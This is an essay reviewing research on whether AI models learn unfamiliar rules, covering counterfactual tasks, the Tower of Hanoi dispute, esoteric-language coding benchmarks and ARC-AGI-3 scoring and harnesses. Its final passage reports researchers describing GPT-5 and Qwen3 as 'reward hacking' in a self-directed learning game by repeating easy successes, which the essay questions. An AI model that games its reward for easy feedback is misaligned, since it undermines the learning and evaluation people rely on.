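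Greater reliability can also look like a new ability when a task has many steps. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time completes 20 steps in a row about 12 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step, it completes them 82 per cent of the time. Someone who gives an agent a day's work would see that as a new ability, even if the agent could already usually do each step.

On balance, Yue's finding looks right for fairly short training runs on small open models, but nobody has shown that it holds more generally.

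### From small models to frontier models

The failure *rates* in these experiments almost certainly don't apply to frontier models. A score of 0.01 per cent after training on two operations can't be used to predict the score of a model trained on a large part of the public internet. Li and Webb's results suggest that frontier models should do much better, because their training data is far more varied. Li and Webb also caution that their networks developed only some of the mechanisms other researchers have found in large language models, and that it is unclear how the process unfolds when training is long and mixed.

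Other findings don't depend on model size. If every attempt in a group fails, the algorithm that Cai describes learns nothing from that group, however large the model, although a developer can avoid the problem with easier tasks, partial credit or a teacher. Vafa's example refutes the general claim that a model which predicts well must have found the underlying law, but it doesn't show how often frontier models fail to find one.

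The rapid progress of frontier models on research mathematics doesn't settle the matter either, because developers changed the pre-training, the reinforcement learning and the amount of computation per answer together, and outsiders can't tell which produced the gains. Tests of commercial models on altered problems can show whether a model copes with a change, but not exactly what its training left out.

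A large laboratory could settle much of the dispute over reinforcement learning with models it already has. It would take the model from just before a long, varied run of reinforcement learning and give it, say, 10,000 attempts at each of several hundred new problems with machine-checked answers. If the finished model reliably solved many problems that the earlier one had never solved, reinforcement learning would have added ability in any useful sense. If it solved almost none of them, Yue's conclusion would hold for the most advanced models too.

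Testing whether frontier models learn rules would be more expensive. Researchers would have to remove every example of a particular rule from the pre-training data, including paraphrases, which standard filters mostly miss. They would then train several models that differ in size and in the variety of the remaining data, and test each one on the missing rule. If failures became rare as variety increased, Marcus's objection would be much weaker against large models. If failures persisted even in the largest model with the most varied data, it would mean that broad training hides the weakness without fixing it.

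## Frontier models on unfamiliar rules and languages

With a commercial model, researchers can instead take a kind of problem it was surely trained on and change a rule so that the familiar answer is wrong.

### Familiar problems with altered rules

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed the usual rules of eleven tasks. One task was adding two-digit numbers in base nine, where 10 comes straight after 8, so 27 + 62 makes 100 instead of 89. GPT-4 was nearly always right in base ten but much less reliable in base nine. To check that it had understood the instruction, the researchers also asked easier questions about the altered rule, such as which number comes next. GPT-4 did better in bases eight and sixteen, which programmers use, than in nine and eleven. It probably had a real method of addition, since a model that had only memorised ordinary sums would have failed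 in every unusual base. But the method probably worked best in the bases GPT-4 had seen most often, since a fully general one should be about as reliable in base nine as in base eight.

People might also make mistakes in base nine, so a fair comparison has to test them too. In *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) tested both people and GPT models on letter puzzles. In a typical puzzle, ABCD becomes ABCE, and the solver has to change IJKL in the same way. When the puzzles used a scrambled alphabet, with the new order given in the question, people's scores stayed high but the GPT models' scores fell sharply. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) argued in reply, in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, that the models had trouble counting positions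 in the new alphabet, not with the analogy. They showed that GPT-4 could solve such puzzles when it could write and run code.

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024) at Apple made smaller changes, turning school maths questions into templates and varying the names and numbers. Scores tended to fall when the numbers changed, and fell much further, by up to 65 per cent, when the question included an irrelevant detail. In one example, somebody picks kiwis over three days and five of them are rather small. Some models subtracted the five. A hurried pupil might well do the same, because school questions rarely include a number that isn't needed. The study had no human baseline, so it can't show that models are worse at this than people.

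The models in all three studies date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to current ones.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), also at Apple, gave step-by-step reasoning models puzzles that could be made gradually harder, including the Tower of Hanoi. With *n* disks, the shortest solution takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves, so 10 disks need 1,023 moves and 15 need 32,767. Models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the small versions, but their accuracy collapsed to zero beyond a certain size. As they approached that size, they also began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had room for longer ones. Including the solution procedure in the prompt didn't prevent the collapse.

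Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which he wrote with the model Claude Opus, partly as a joke. He made two serious objections: the longest solutions exceeded the models' maximum output, and the models were scored zero on some river-crossing puzzles that had no solution. He also asked models for a short program that prints the moves for the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, and they wrote it without difficulty.

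Both complaints are right, but they explain only part of the collapse. At about ten tokens a move, solving the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks takes over 300,000 tokens, far beyond the limit. Ten disks take only about 10,000, well within the limit, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed there too. Models also failed on river crossings small enough to have a solution.

Ordinary slips adding up over many steps could explain more of it. A model that is 99.9 per cent accurate on each move would complete 1,023 moves without an error in 36 per cent of attempts, and would almost never complete 32,767. Meyerson and colleagues (2025) supported this explanation in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They split the 20-disk puzzle into single moves, had a language model vote repeatedly on each one, and completed all 1,048,575 without a mistake. However, they also supplied the method, so the result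 shows that the model could carry it out reliably, but not that it could have discovered it.

The Apple team didn't test people. Many people could explain how to move the disks, but few would write out all 1,023 moves correctly by hand, and most would think it sensible to write a program instead. It is much less clear whether the program counts as solving the puzzle. The same question comes up on a larger scale with unfamiliar programming languages.

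### Easy problems in strange languages

Aman Sharma and Paras Chopra built *EsoLang-Bench* from 80 exercises that current models find easy in Python, such as adding two integers or checking whether brackets balance. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 80 in Python, while Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-235B missed one each. These four models and o4-mini then attempted the same exercises in five esoteric languages, which their inventors made awkward on purpose:

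- Brainfuck has eight one-character commands, which move along a row of memory cells and change the number in the current cell.
- Befunge-98 programs are grids of characters, and execution can run through them in four directions.
- Whitespace uses only spaces, tabs and line breaks.
- Unlambda has no variables and builds everything, including numbers, by applying functions to functions.
- Shakespeare programs look like plays, in which characters set each other's values by exchanging compliments and insults.

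Each prompt included documentation for the language. A model got credit for an exercise only if its program passed all six tests. In some runs, the model also got up to five rounds of feedback showing its program's output, the expected output and any error message.

The best result was from GPT-5.4, which solved 9 of 80 exercises (11.2 per cent) in Befunge-98 with feedback. No model solved any exercise in Whitespace, or any beyond the 20 easiest in the other languages. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised the average score by 0.8 points, which could easily be chance. Giving the models eight attempts raised it by little more.

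Adding two numbers in Brainfuck shows why such simple exercises become hard. A program reads one character at a time, and the character "5" arrives as its code number, 53. A program that simply adds the inputs "5" and "7" gets 53 + 55 = 108, which is the code for the letter "l". To print "12", a program has to convert the characters to numbers, add them and convert the sum back to characters digit by digit. It also has to handle minus signs, and no cell can hold a number above 255.

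In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, most of GPT-5.4's programs were valid, but many produced the wrong output. In the other three languages, 70 to 100 per cent of its programs failed before they could run. Models asked to write in Whitespace often put visible text around or inside the program, even after being told not to.

Sharma and Chopra presented the gap on the *EsoLang-Bench* project page as evidence that models write code from memorised training data "rather than genuine programming reasoning". If so, the same models should still have failed with better tools.

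### The same languages with a workspace

*Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) tested six agents on four of the languages, leaving out Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow. Not all the agents failed. An agent worked through all 80 exercises in one session and could edit files, run programs any number of times and reuse what it had written for earlier exercises. For each exercise, it could submit a program to hidden tests up to three times. After each submission, it was told how many tests the program had passed but not what was in them.

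| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.8% | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 87.5% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 70.0% | 80.0% | 15.0% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8% | 21.3% | 13.8% | 6.3% | 32.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3% | 7.5% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 24.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3% | 2.5% | 6.3% | 5.0% | 11.3% |

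Two repeat sessions for every agent and language gave nearly the same results. GPT-5.4 had solved at most 5 of the 80 Brainfuck exercises in EsoLang-Bench when given a prompt and five rounds of feedback, but it solved 79 when it could use a computer.

The workspace didn't help every model equally, though. Kimi K2.5 stayed near the bottom in every language except Whitespace. When the team varied the number of test runs allowed per exercise from three to unlimited, Opus improved with more runs while Haiku stayed near zero, so the extra runs helped only agents that could learn from them.

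### Programs that write programs

The strongest agents often wrote Python programs that generated Brainfuck code instead of writing the Brainfuck directly. Sharma and colleagues call this strategy metaprogramming, and nothing in the prompt suggested it.

According to the logs, Opus 4.6 wrote its first three Brainfuck programs by hand, the longest of which had 115 characters. For the fourth exercise, adding two integers, it wrote 1,884 characters by hand, and the program failed the hidden tests. It then wrote a small Python library and used it to generate a program of 24,500 characters, which passed.

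The library made the task manageable because Brainfuck doesn't let programmers name memory cells. To add one cell to another, a programmer has to count the steps between them, and one miscount can make the rest of the program go wrong. Opus's library tracked the current position and gave each cell a role, such as a digit or a minus sign. Opus could then write Python to copy one cell to another, and the library produced the correct Brainfuck code. When a test failed, Opus corrected the Python and generated the Brainfuck again.

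The library also grew. In a separate session with looser rules, Opus needed the least common multiple of two numbers. It had already written routines for multiplication and for the greatest common divisor, and it combined them using

lcm(*a*, *b*) = *a* ÷ gcd(*a*, *b*) × *b*

It chose to divide before multiplying because this keeps the intermediate numbers small, which matters when every digit takes up a cell.

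Sharma and colleagues tested how much the generators contributed by forbidding them. Without generators, Opus solved 27 Brainfuck exercises instead of 64, and GPT-5.4 solved 29 instead of 79. Both models' scores also fell sharply on Befunge-98. Python wasn't essential, since GPT-5.4 solved 77 Brainfuck exercises with generators written in JavaScript and 79 with generators in Rust, while Opus solved 63 and 55, respectively.

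Part of the drop could come from how the team enforced the ban. They removed the agents' access to the command line, which the agents may also have used for other things, such as running many tests at once. Sharma and colleagues write in their online summary that the ban barely affected Whitespace and Shakespeare, which they say the agents solved without generators. But their paper describes an 84-line Whitespace generator that Opus built before the first exercise, so the ban's small effect on Whitespace needs another explanation.

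### Advice and tools

Telling the weaker agents about this strategy should have helped if they had merely failed to think of it. The team added a summary of Opus's methods to the prompts of three weaker agents, with instructions to treat Python as a compiler, store numbers digit by digit, and fix the generator instead of patching its output. In a further test, the team also gave the agents a small library of working code, taken mostly from Opus's sessions, which contained general-purpose tools but no solutions.

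| Agent | Language | Alone | With advice | With advice and library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | Brainfuck | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Brainfuck | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Haiku 4.5 | Brainfuck | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Befunge-98 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Befunge-98 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Haiku 4.5 | Befunge-98 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The numbers are exercises solved out of 80. Advice alone barely changed the scores, while the library brought Sonnet level with Opus on Brainfuck. Sharma and colleagues found that the weaker agents usually accepted the advice but couldn't carry it out. They wrote generators that produced faulty code, skipped unusual test cases, or went back to patching the output by hand. The hardest part was getting the first few tools to work. Given those tools, Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini could do much of the rest, but Haiku still couldn't combine them into working programs.

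The Befunge-98 result is harder to interpret, because the library for that language was mainly a simulator for checking programs. The agents could already run an interpreter without limit, so it isn't obvious why another one raised GPT-5.4 mini's score from 15 to 64.

### Avoiding the unfamiliar, or mastering it

A critic can say that the successful agents avoided what the test was meant to measure. They turned an unfamiliar problem into a Python problem, and they have had more practice in Python than any human could get in a lifetime. In Chollet's terms, they had enormous prior knowledge and little left to work out. Even that may not have been new, since people have published programs that translate other languages into Brainfuck, and the prompt included the standard sequences for copying a cell and adding two cells. Sharma and colleagues claim only that the languages are far rarer than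 ordinary ones, not that they were absent from the training data. When the agents had to write Brainfuck themselves, both failed on more than half of the exercises.

The other reading is that the agents did what any good programmer would do. Programmers rarely write long programs in the numeric instructions that a processor executes. They write in a more convenient language and let a compiler translate, and nobody takes this as a sign that they don't understand computers. Writing a working Brainfuck generator also requires knowing exactly what each Brainfuck command does. An agent that misunderstood the language would have repeated its mistake throughout the 24,500 characters of generated code.

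Skill in Python can't be the whole explanation either. Sonnet and Opus scored almost the same, 79.2 and 79.6 per cent, on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether agents can fix reported faults in popular Python projects. On Brainfuck, Sonnet scored 15 per cent and Opus 80. Only Opus managed to apply its skill in Python to the unfamiliar language.

The results under the ban on generators also give some support to the more favourable reading. GPT-5.4 solved 29 Brainfuck exercises by hand in the workspace, where it had files and more chances to test its work, compared with 5 in EsoLang-Bench. It had learned to write some Brainfuck, but not reliably enough for long programs.

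The second reading seems better if the question is whether an agent can cope with a system it has rarely met. Noticing that a hard problem can become a familiar one is a large part of what people mean by intelligence. But the result doesn't show that the agents could cope when no such translation exists. The scores under the ban are the better guide to that, and they are also more useful for comparing newer models, because 99.7 per cent leaves almost no room for improvement.

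### No human baseline

Neither study measured people. For *EsoLang-Bench*, one author wrote reference solutions to most of the exercises in all five languages, using an interpreter and the documentation that the models received. Sharma and Chopra conclude that the documentation was sufficient, and that the models failed because the languages lay outside their training distribution. The first conclusion is fair, but the second doesn't follow, because they report no limit on how often the author could test a program, while the models had at most five rounds of feedback. They also say that writing the solutions was not a comparison between people and models.

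A useful human baseline would be fairly easy to set up. Professional programmers who had never used Brainfuck could attempt the 80 exercises with the same documentation and workspace, half of them with generators and half without. Without generators, they might not solve many more than GPT-5.4's 29, but they might also reach that score after far fewer test runs, as Chollet and Sutskever would expect. Without such a baseline, the present results show large differences between models but not whether any model learns a new language better or worse than a person.

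### Rare, or just difficult?

The other gap in the evidence is that the languages are both rare and very hard to use. On GitHub, the main code-sharing site, 684,596 public repositories carry the Python topic label, about 340 times as many as carry the Brainfuck label and over 60,000 times as many as carry the Shakespeare label. But Python can also add two integers in one short line, and a skilled programmer with years of Brainfuck experience would still find Python much easier.

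If rarity were the main problem, models should do worst in the rarest languages. The two studies don't show this:

| Language | Public repositories | Best score in EsoLang-Bench | Average of the six agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% | 35% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | 84% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% | 48% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2% | Not tested |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% | 48% |

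The agents did worst on the most common of the four languages. Sharma and Chopra attribute the zero score on Whitespace to its scarcity, but they count Befunge-98 among the better-represented languages even though it has fewer repositories. The design of a language seems to matter at least as much as its rarity, though five languages are too few for a firm conclusion and repository counts are a rough measure.

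Sharma and Chopra reply that difficulty alone can't explain such low scores, because models do well on olympiad mathematics and have made mathematical discoveries. But this doesn't quite answer the objection, because solving hard problems is different from writing thousands of symbols in a row without a mistake. Sharma and Chopra accept that a proper test would need an artificial language with syntax as complex as an ordinary language's, and would have to vary how much training models get on it.

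Examples had almost no effect in EsoLang-Bench, but they helped models in two languages that resemble Python, though the comparison is only partial. For *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages*, Wang, Amjith and colleagues (2025) gave models correct solutions to similar problems. Accuracy rose from 16.7 to 30.8 per cent in Pyth, a very terse relative of Python, and from 51 to 65 per cent in Minipy. Sharma and Chopra suggest that examples help when a model can connect them to a language it already knows, which seems plausible. In an earlier abstract of *EsoLang-Bench*, they made the stronger claim that examples mainly activate what a model learned in training and do not enable genuine learning. That is hard to reconcile with how much agents improved by running their own programs and studying the results.

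### A language without a manual

In all these tests, the model receives the rules and has to apply them. In EsoBench, it has to discover by experiment how a new programming language works. Because the language is new, the model can't have learned it from public programs. An agent also can't start by writing a generator, since it first has to find out what the commands do.

The design doesn't remove all prior knowledge. A new language may still have loops and variables, and a model that knows hundreds of languages can make good guesses about them, as an experienced programmer would. But the model has to test its guesses about unknown commands, so success depends much more on choosing informative experiments and giving up wrong ideas. Games without instructions require the same skill, and researchers have also tested people on them.

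## Learning the rules of an unknown game

Someone who starts an unfamiliar video game without instructions has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, puts models in the same position and counts their moves. The best model at launch scored 0.5 per cent. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 or 99.9 per cent, depending on how much of its earlier reasoning the harness kept.

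### From static grids to games

The first ARC test came out in 2019 with Chollet's paper on skill-acquisition efficiency. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and one hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rules draw only on ideas that people acquire very early, for example that objects hold together or that a shape has an inside and an outside.

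Language models made little progress on the ARC-AGI benchmark for years. According to a statement by Chollet, reproduced in Willison (2024), GPT-3 scored 0 per cent in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5 per cent in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7 per cent, and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained o3 on the benchmark's public practice tasks.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It kept the grids but required more steps of reasoning, so an average task took people about 300 seconds instead of 30. ARC Prize (2025) reported single-digit scores for reasoning systems and zero for language models on their own. Sixteen months later Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

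ARC Prize doubts that general reasoning explains all of this rise. Its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), describes how a developer could have a model invent and solve millions of ARC-like tasks, check the solutions automatically and train on the reasoning steps. The report also describes a case in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly called 3 green and 6 magenta, even though the prompt presented the grids as numbers and never mentioned ARC or its colour code. ARC material was therefore very probably in the model's training data, but this doesn't show how much it helped.

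ARC Prize changed the format for its third test, the first change since 2019. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) lists exploration, planning and memory among the abilities the new version requires. The test has 135 games, of which 25 are public. ARC Prize keeps 55 for its competition and uses another 55, the "semi-private" set, to test commercial models. It made the private games harder than the public ones and different from them, so that practice on the public games would help less.

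### How a game goes

On each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press one of five keys, undo, or click on a cell. The game shows the result and waits for the next action, so quick reactions don't help. People see the grid as a picture, while models get the cells as text. The prompt describes the task as a game and gives winning as the goal, but doesn't explain what counts as winning.

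In a public game called cd82, the player wins by repeatedly rotating a container and dipping it in paint until the result matches a target pattern in the top-left corner. Rotation controls which side takes the paint. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reconstructs how Claude Opus 4.7 played the game in spring 2026. By its fourth action, the model had worked out that one key rotated the container, and by its sixth, it had seen another key dip the container in paint. It never connected these two effects with the target pattern, and it scored zero. GPT-5.5 mistook the same game for one about sand or flooding.

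ARC Prize found this in many of the 160 replays it examined. The models often identified what a key did but didn't turn it into a rule they could plan with. Winning a level could even mislead them. In another game, ka59, Opus finished the first level in 37 actions with the mistaken theory that a click teleported a character. The second level required pushing shapes into place, and Opus kept using the same theory until the end.

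Human testers also had trouble, but less. Eight of 11 people finished all six levels of cd82, and two never got past the second.

### Scoring by moves

A program can also win games like these by trying nearly everything. In a preview contest in summer 2025, entries could take up to 96,000 steps per game, according to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025). The two best entries tried as many actions as they could to find a win. ARC Prize therefore made the number of actions part of the final test's score.

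For each level, let *a* be the number of actions the model took and *h* the number in the human baseline. The technical report defines the level score as

*S* = min(1.15, *h* ÷ *a*)<sup>2</sup>

where "min" means the smaller of the two values. Suppose the baseline is 10 actions and a player takes 20. Then *h* ÷ *a* is 0.5, and the score is 0.5<sup>2</sup>, or 25 per cent. Twice as many actions therefore earn a quarter of the credit, and ten times as many earn 1 per cent. (As printed, the formula lets a very fast player score 132 per cent on a level, but the report's text and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* both give a maximum of 115.)

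Later levels count for more, partly because a player can sometimes win an early one by luck. Someone pressing keys at random would finish the first level of a game called ls20 about once in 355 attempts. In a game with *n* levels,

game score = (1 × *S*<sub>1</sub> + 2 × *S*<sub>2</sub> + … + *n* × *S*<sub>n</sub>) ÷ (1 + 2 + … + *n*)

and an unfinished level scores zero. A player who takes twice the baseline number of actions on every level gets 25 per cent for the game. In a five-level game, a player who does this on four levels and never finishes the fifth gets 0.25 × 10 ÷ 15, or 16.7 per cent. The game score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels finished, so speed on easy levels doesn't make up for failing the hard ones. The overall score is the average across games.

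Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason for any length of time between them. To limit the cost, ARC Prize ends a model's attempt at a level after five times the baseline number of actions.

The score depends on both how many levels a model finishes and how many actions it uses, so it is easy to misread as the share of games solved. A model could score 30 per cent by finishing every level with about 1.8 times the baseline number of actions, or by matching people on levels that carry 30 per cent of the weight and failing the rest.

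### Who set the baseline

ARC Prize recruited members of the public to a testing centre in San Francisco, without selecting them for any skill. It paid them 115 to 140 dollars for a 90-minute session, plus 5 dollars for each game they solved. The technical report lists 486 participants and 2,893 attempts, including attempts at candidate games that ARC Prize later dropped. About ten people tried each game once, with a soft limit of 20 minutes and a hard limit of 30. ARC Prize excluded the sessions of a few people who rushed through the games with little effort.

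At launch, the second-best player on each level set the baseline. Soon afterwards, in April 2026, ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* announced a switch to the median player, because one lucky early choice could make the old baseline too hard to match. If four or five people finish a level, the third-fastest now sets the baseline. ARC Prize also raised the maximum score for a level from 100 to 115 per cent, so that one poor level would no longer spoil the score for an otherwise strong game. Together, the changes raised scores by about half a percentage point, far too little to explain the later gains.

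ARC Prize often says that people can solve 100 per cent of the games. This means that at least two people finished each game, not that a typical person finishes all of them. In ARC Prize's table for the 25 public games, 145 of 342 attempts (42 per cent) ended in a full solution. The Decoder warned at the launch that the figures for people and machines were not on the same scale. Yet in July, Alberto still wrote in the newsletter post *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that people reliably score above 90 per cent. OpenAI estimated from the official logs that the average tester scored 48 per cent on the public games, which fits the 42 per cent much better.

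The baseline is also higher than an average tester's performance, because it covers only people who finished the level. In the public game bp35, only two of 14 people finished the last level, so the slower of the two set its baseline. A model that matches the baseline on every level does better than most testers.

### What the model remembers

These are the best-known scores on the semi-private games with ARC Prize's own harness:

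| When in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| By July | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

Opus 5's score seems to reflect a mix of games it mastered and games it failed. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 solved five games no model had solved before, four of them at or above human level.

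OpenAI thought the harness was partly responsible for the low scores before Astra. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and the short notes that went with them, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Each frame has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold at most 42 frames, and many games take far more turns than that.

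OpenAI ran the public games again with two settings that it uses in its own products. One kept the private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarised old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI wanted a better score, but its explanation led to a clear prediction, which ARC Prize's own tests of Astra confirmed.

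ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The other, the "Provider Adapter", also preserves hidden reasoning between turns and compacts long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
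| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the second harness, the amount of reasoning per turn hardly mattered. Astra scored 96.7 per cent even with the reasoning effort set to none, which should have left little hidden reasoning to preserve. Much of this high score probably came from keeping a better record of the whole game.

### Which comparison is fair

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects that many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, although the two models used different harnesses. TNW had made the same mistake. For ranking the models, the right comparison is Astra's 62.7 per cent against Sol's 7.8, because both scores came from the standard harness.

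For comparing models with people, though, the second harness seems fairer. Human testers could remember their earlier reasoning when they pressed the next key, so a model that loses its reasoning between moves has a handicap that no human tester had. TNW's headline also goes too far, because the two settings supply no information about the games. Astra had to work out whatever it remembered about a game by playing.

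Chollet had already accepted this kind of setting in July, when he replied to OpenAI's results, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He ruled out harnesses built for the test or containing knowledge of its format. He said general settings available to every customer were fair, as long as testers report them and the cost. He acknowledged that this could make companies harder to compare.

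Custom harnesses show why he draws the line there. ARC Prize had researchers build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on the rest. With one from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent in a variant of one game, but in another game it scored 0 with or without the harness. A person had presumably supplied strategies that suited the first game, so the 97.1 per cent partly measured that person's intelligence. TNW reports that Opus 5 later went from 30.2 per cent to clearing every level with an Nvidia harness, a result that is hard to interpret for the same reason.

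ARC Prize also took the Duke result as evidence that models can read the grids well enough, but *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues in its title that success depends on perception rather than planning. It reports a score of 16.53 on the hidden competition games, where a program gets nine hours on a single graphics processor and no network access. Both could be right, since a system small enough to run within those limits may have trouble reading grids that a frontier model reads easily.

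Under the second harness, Astra's position also differed from a person's. Astra received exact cell values and could keep a precise written record, while the testers looked at a screen and had no scratch pad. Astra wrote its notes in its own shorthand, such as "P=(24,20), empty, facing west" for a character's position and state. Few people could keep dozens of coordinates in their heads.

Even the 62.7 per cent that Astra scored while losing its reasoning after every move may be above the average for first-time human players. OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored 48 per cent on the public games, and the semi-private games are harder for people too. OpenAI has an interest in a low human score, but anyone can check its estimate against the human replays that ARC Prize has published for the public games.

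### Fewer moves at a higher price

With the second harness and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize's staff thought that machines might solve a game but would need much more exploration than people. They now describe a nearly binary pattern, in which a frontier model that understands the rules generally plays about as efficiently as a person.

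But Astra cost much more than the testers. Its best run on the 55 semi-private games cost 18,817 dollars, or about 342 dollars a game. ARC Prize puts the human cost at about 12.78 dollars per attempted game, before bonuses. Since people solved the public games in only 42 per cent of attempts, each solved game cost roughly 35 dollars including the bonus, about a tenth of Astra's cost per game.

ARC Prize also estimates that the electricity a human brain uses in one game costs 0.067 cents. That isn't a fair comparison with Astra's bill, which covers hardware and profit as well as power. Model prices also tend to fall much faster than testers' wages, so cost is probably the least lasting part of the human advantage.

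The result is strong evidence against the claim that machines need far more practice than people in a new environment, since at least one model needs less in games of this kind. The result doesn't refute Chollet's broader claim, because his measure also takes prior knowledge into account. Astra had trained on far more text than anyone could read, and may also have practised on very similar games.

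There is some reason to suspect that Astra was trained on similar puzzles, since it came out more than five months after the format became public. The Decoder raised the same worry about Opus 5, which Anthropic also developed after the format was known. Reinforcement learning on such puzzles could have taught either model to explore, look for rules and drop bad ideas, even if the training included none of the private games.

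Results for Opus 5 on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, fit this explanation. Opus 5 scored 43.4, about level with two other models, and improved much less over Opus 4.8 than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It wrote out the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning concluded that the pattern fits training on puzzles of the same genre, although his test can't identify what Anthropic trained on.

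Such training would make the result less surprising, but it would still be meaningful. Many of the human testers had surely played video games before, and they too brought habits of exploring and looking for rules. Each private game still has its own mechanics, which the player has to discover. A model that had only memorised practice games would not beat the median successful player on nearly every level of games it had never seen.

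Commercial games released after a model's training are another possible test. OpenAI cites a demonstration by Ethan Mollick in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, which came out after the model's knowledge cutoff. This is weaker evidence than ARC-AGI-3 because it was one run of a sequel to a well-known game, and Sol had already beaten the original.

### Choosing what to learn

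According to Semafor, Chollet said at the launch that any rapid improvement in scores would be real progress towards AGI. That improvement came within six months. ARC Prize now calls Astra a "step-function change", but its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". ARC Prize had said from the start that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, so this caution isn't simply a change of standards. The published result also covers only the semi-private games, whereas the technical report defined beating the test as matching human efficiency across all the private ones.

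ARC Prize's main reservation is that the games are deterministic and closed-ended. The same action in the same state always has the same result, and each level has a fixed win condition that someone designed. At work, a person may do the right thing and still get a bad result, or may have to decide which problem is worth solving. ARC Prize says it is considering how to test open-ended innovation and AI systems that improve themselves. Case and Danger already use the name ARC-AGI-4 for a test of open-ended innovation in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026).

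A psychology experiment gives an early idea of what happens when players choose their own goals. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) compared 175 people with five models in a game about alchemy. On each turn, players picked one of six potions and tried to brew it by choosing two or four ingredients in the right order. Players saw only whether the recipe had worked. After some practice, they had 144 turns to use as they liked. They then took a surprise test on all six potions and two new ones whose recipes they could infer from the others.

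People brewed the potion they had chosen on 40 per cent of their free turns. In the surprise test they got 64 per cent right, but only 15 per cent on the recipes they had to infer. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B succeeded more often than people during the free turns, but their scores dropped sharply in the test. They had mostly kept brewing potions they already knew how to make. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did poorly throughout. Gemini 2.5 Pro was nearly perfect on the six potions and scored close to people on the two new ones.

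Molinaro and colleagues describe the behaviour of GPT-5 and Qwen3 as a sign of "reward hacking", or exploiting an easy way to get positive feedback. That seems a little harsh, because nobody had asked the players to learn every recipe or warned them about a test. A player who picks a familiar potion and brews it has achieved the goal it chose. Interestingly, many people in the same position kept trying new recipes, even though they got no reward for it.

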